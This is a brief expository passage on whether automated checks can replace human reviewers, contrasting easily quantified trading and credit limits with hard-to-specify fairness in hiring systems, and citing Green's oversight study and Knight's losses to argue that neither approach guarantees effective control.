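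Whether automated checks can replace a reviewer depends partly on the work. A trading system can send thousands of orders while a person reads one, and a credit limit is easy to express as a number. It is much harder to write a rule that determines whether a hiring system has treated an applicant fairly. Green's study of oversight policies and Knight's losses suggest that neither automated checks nor human review guarantees effective control.
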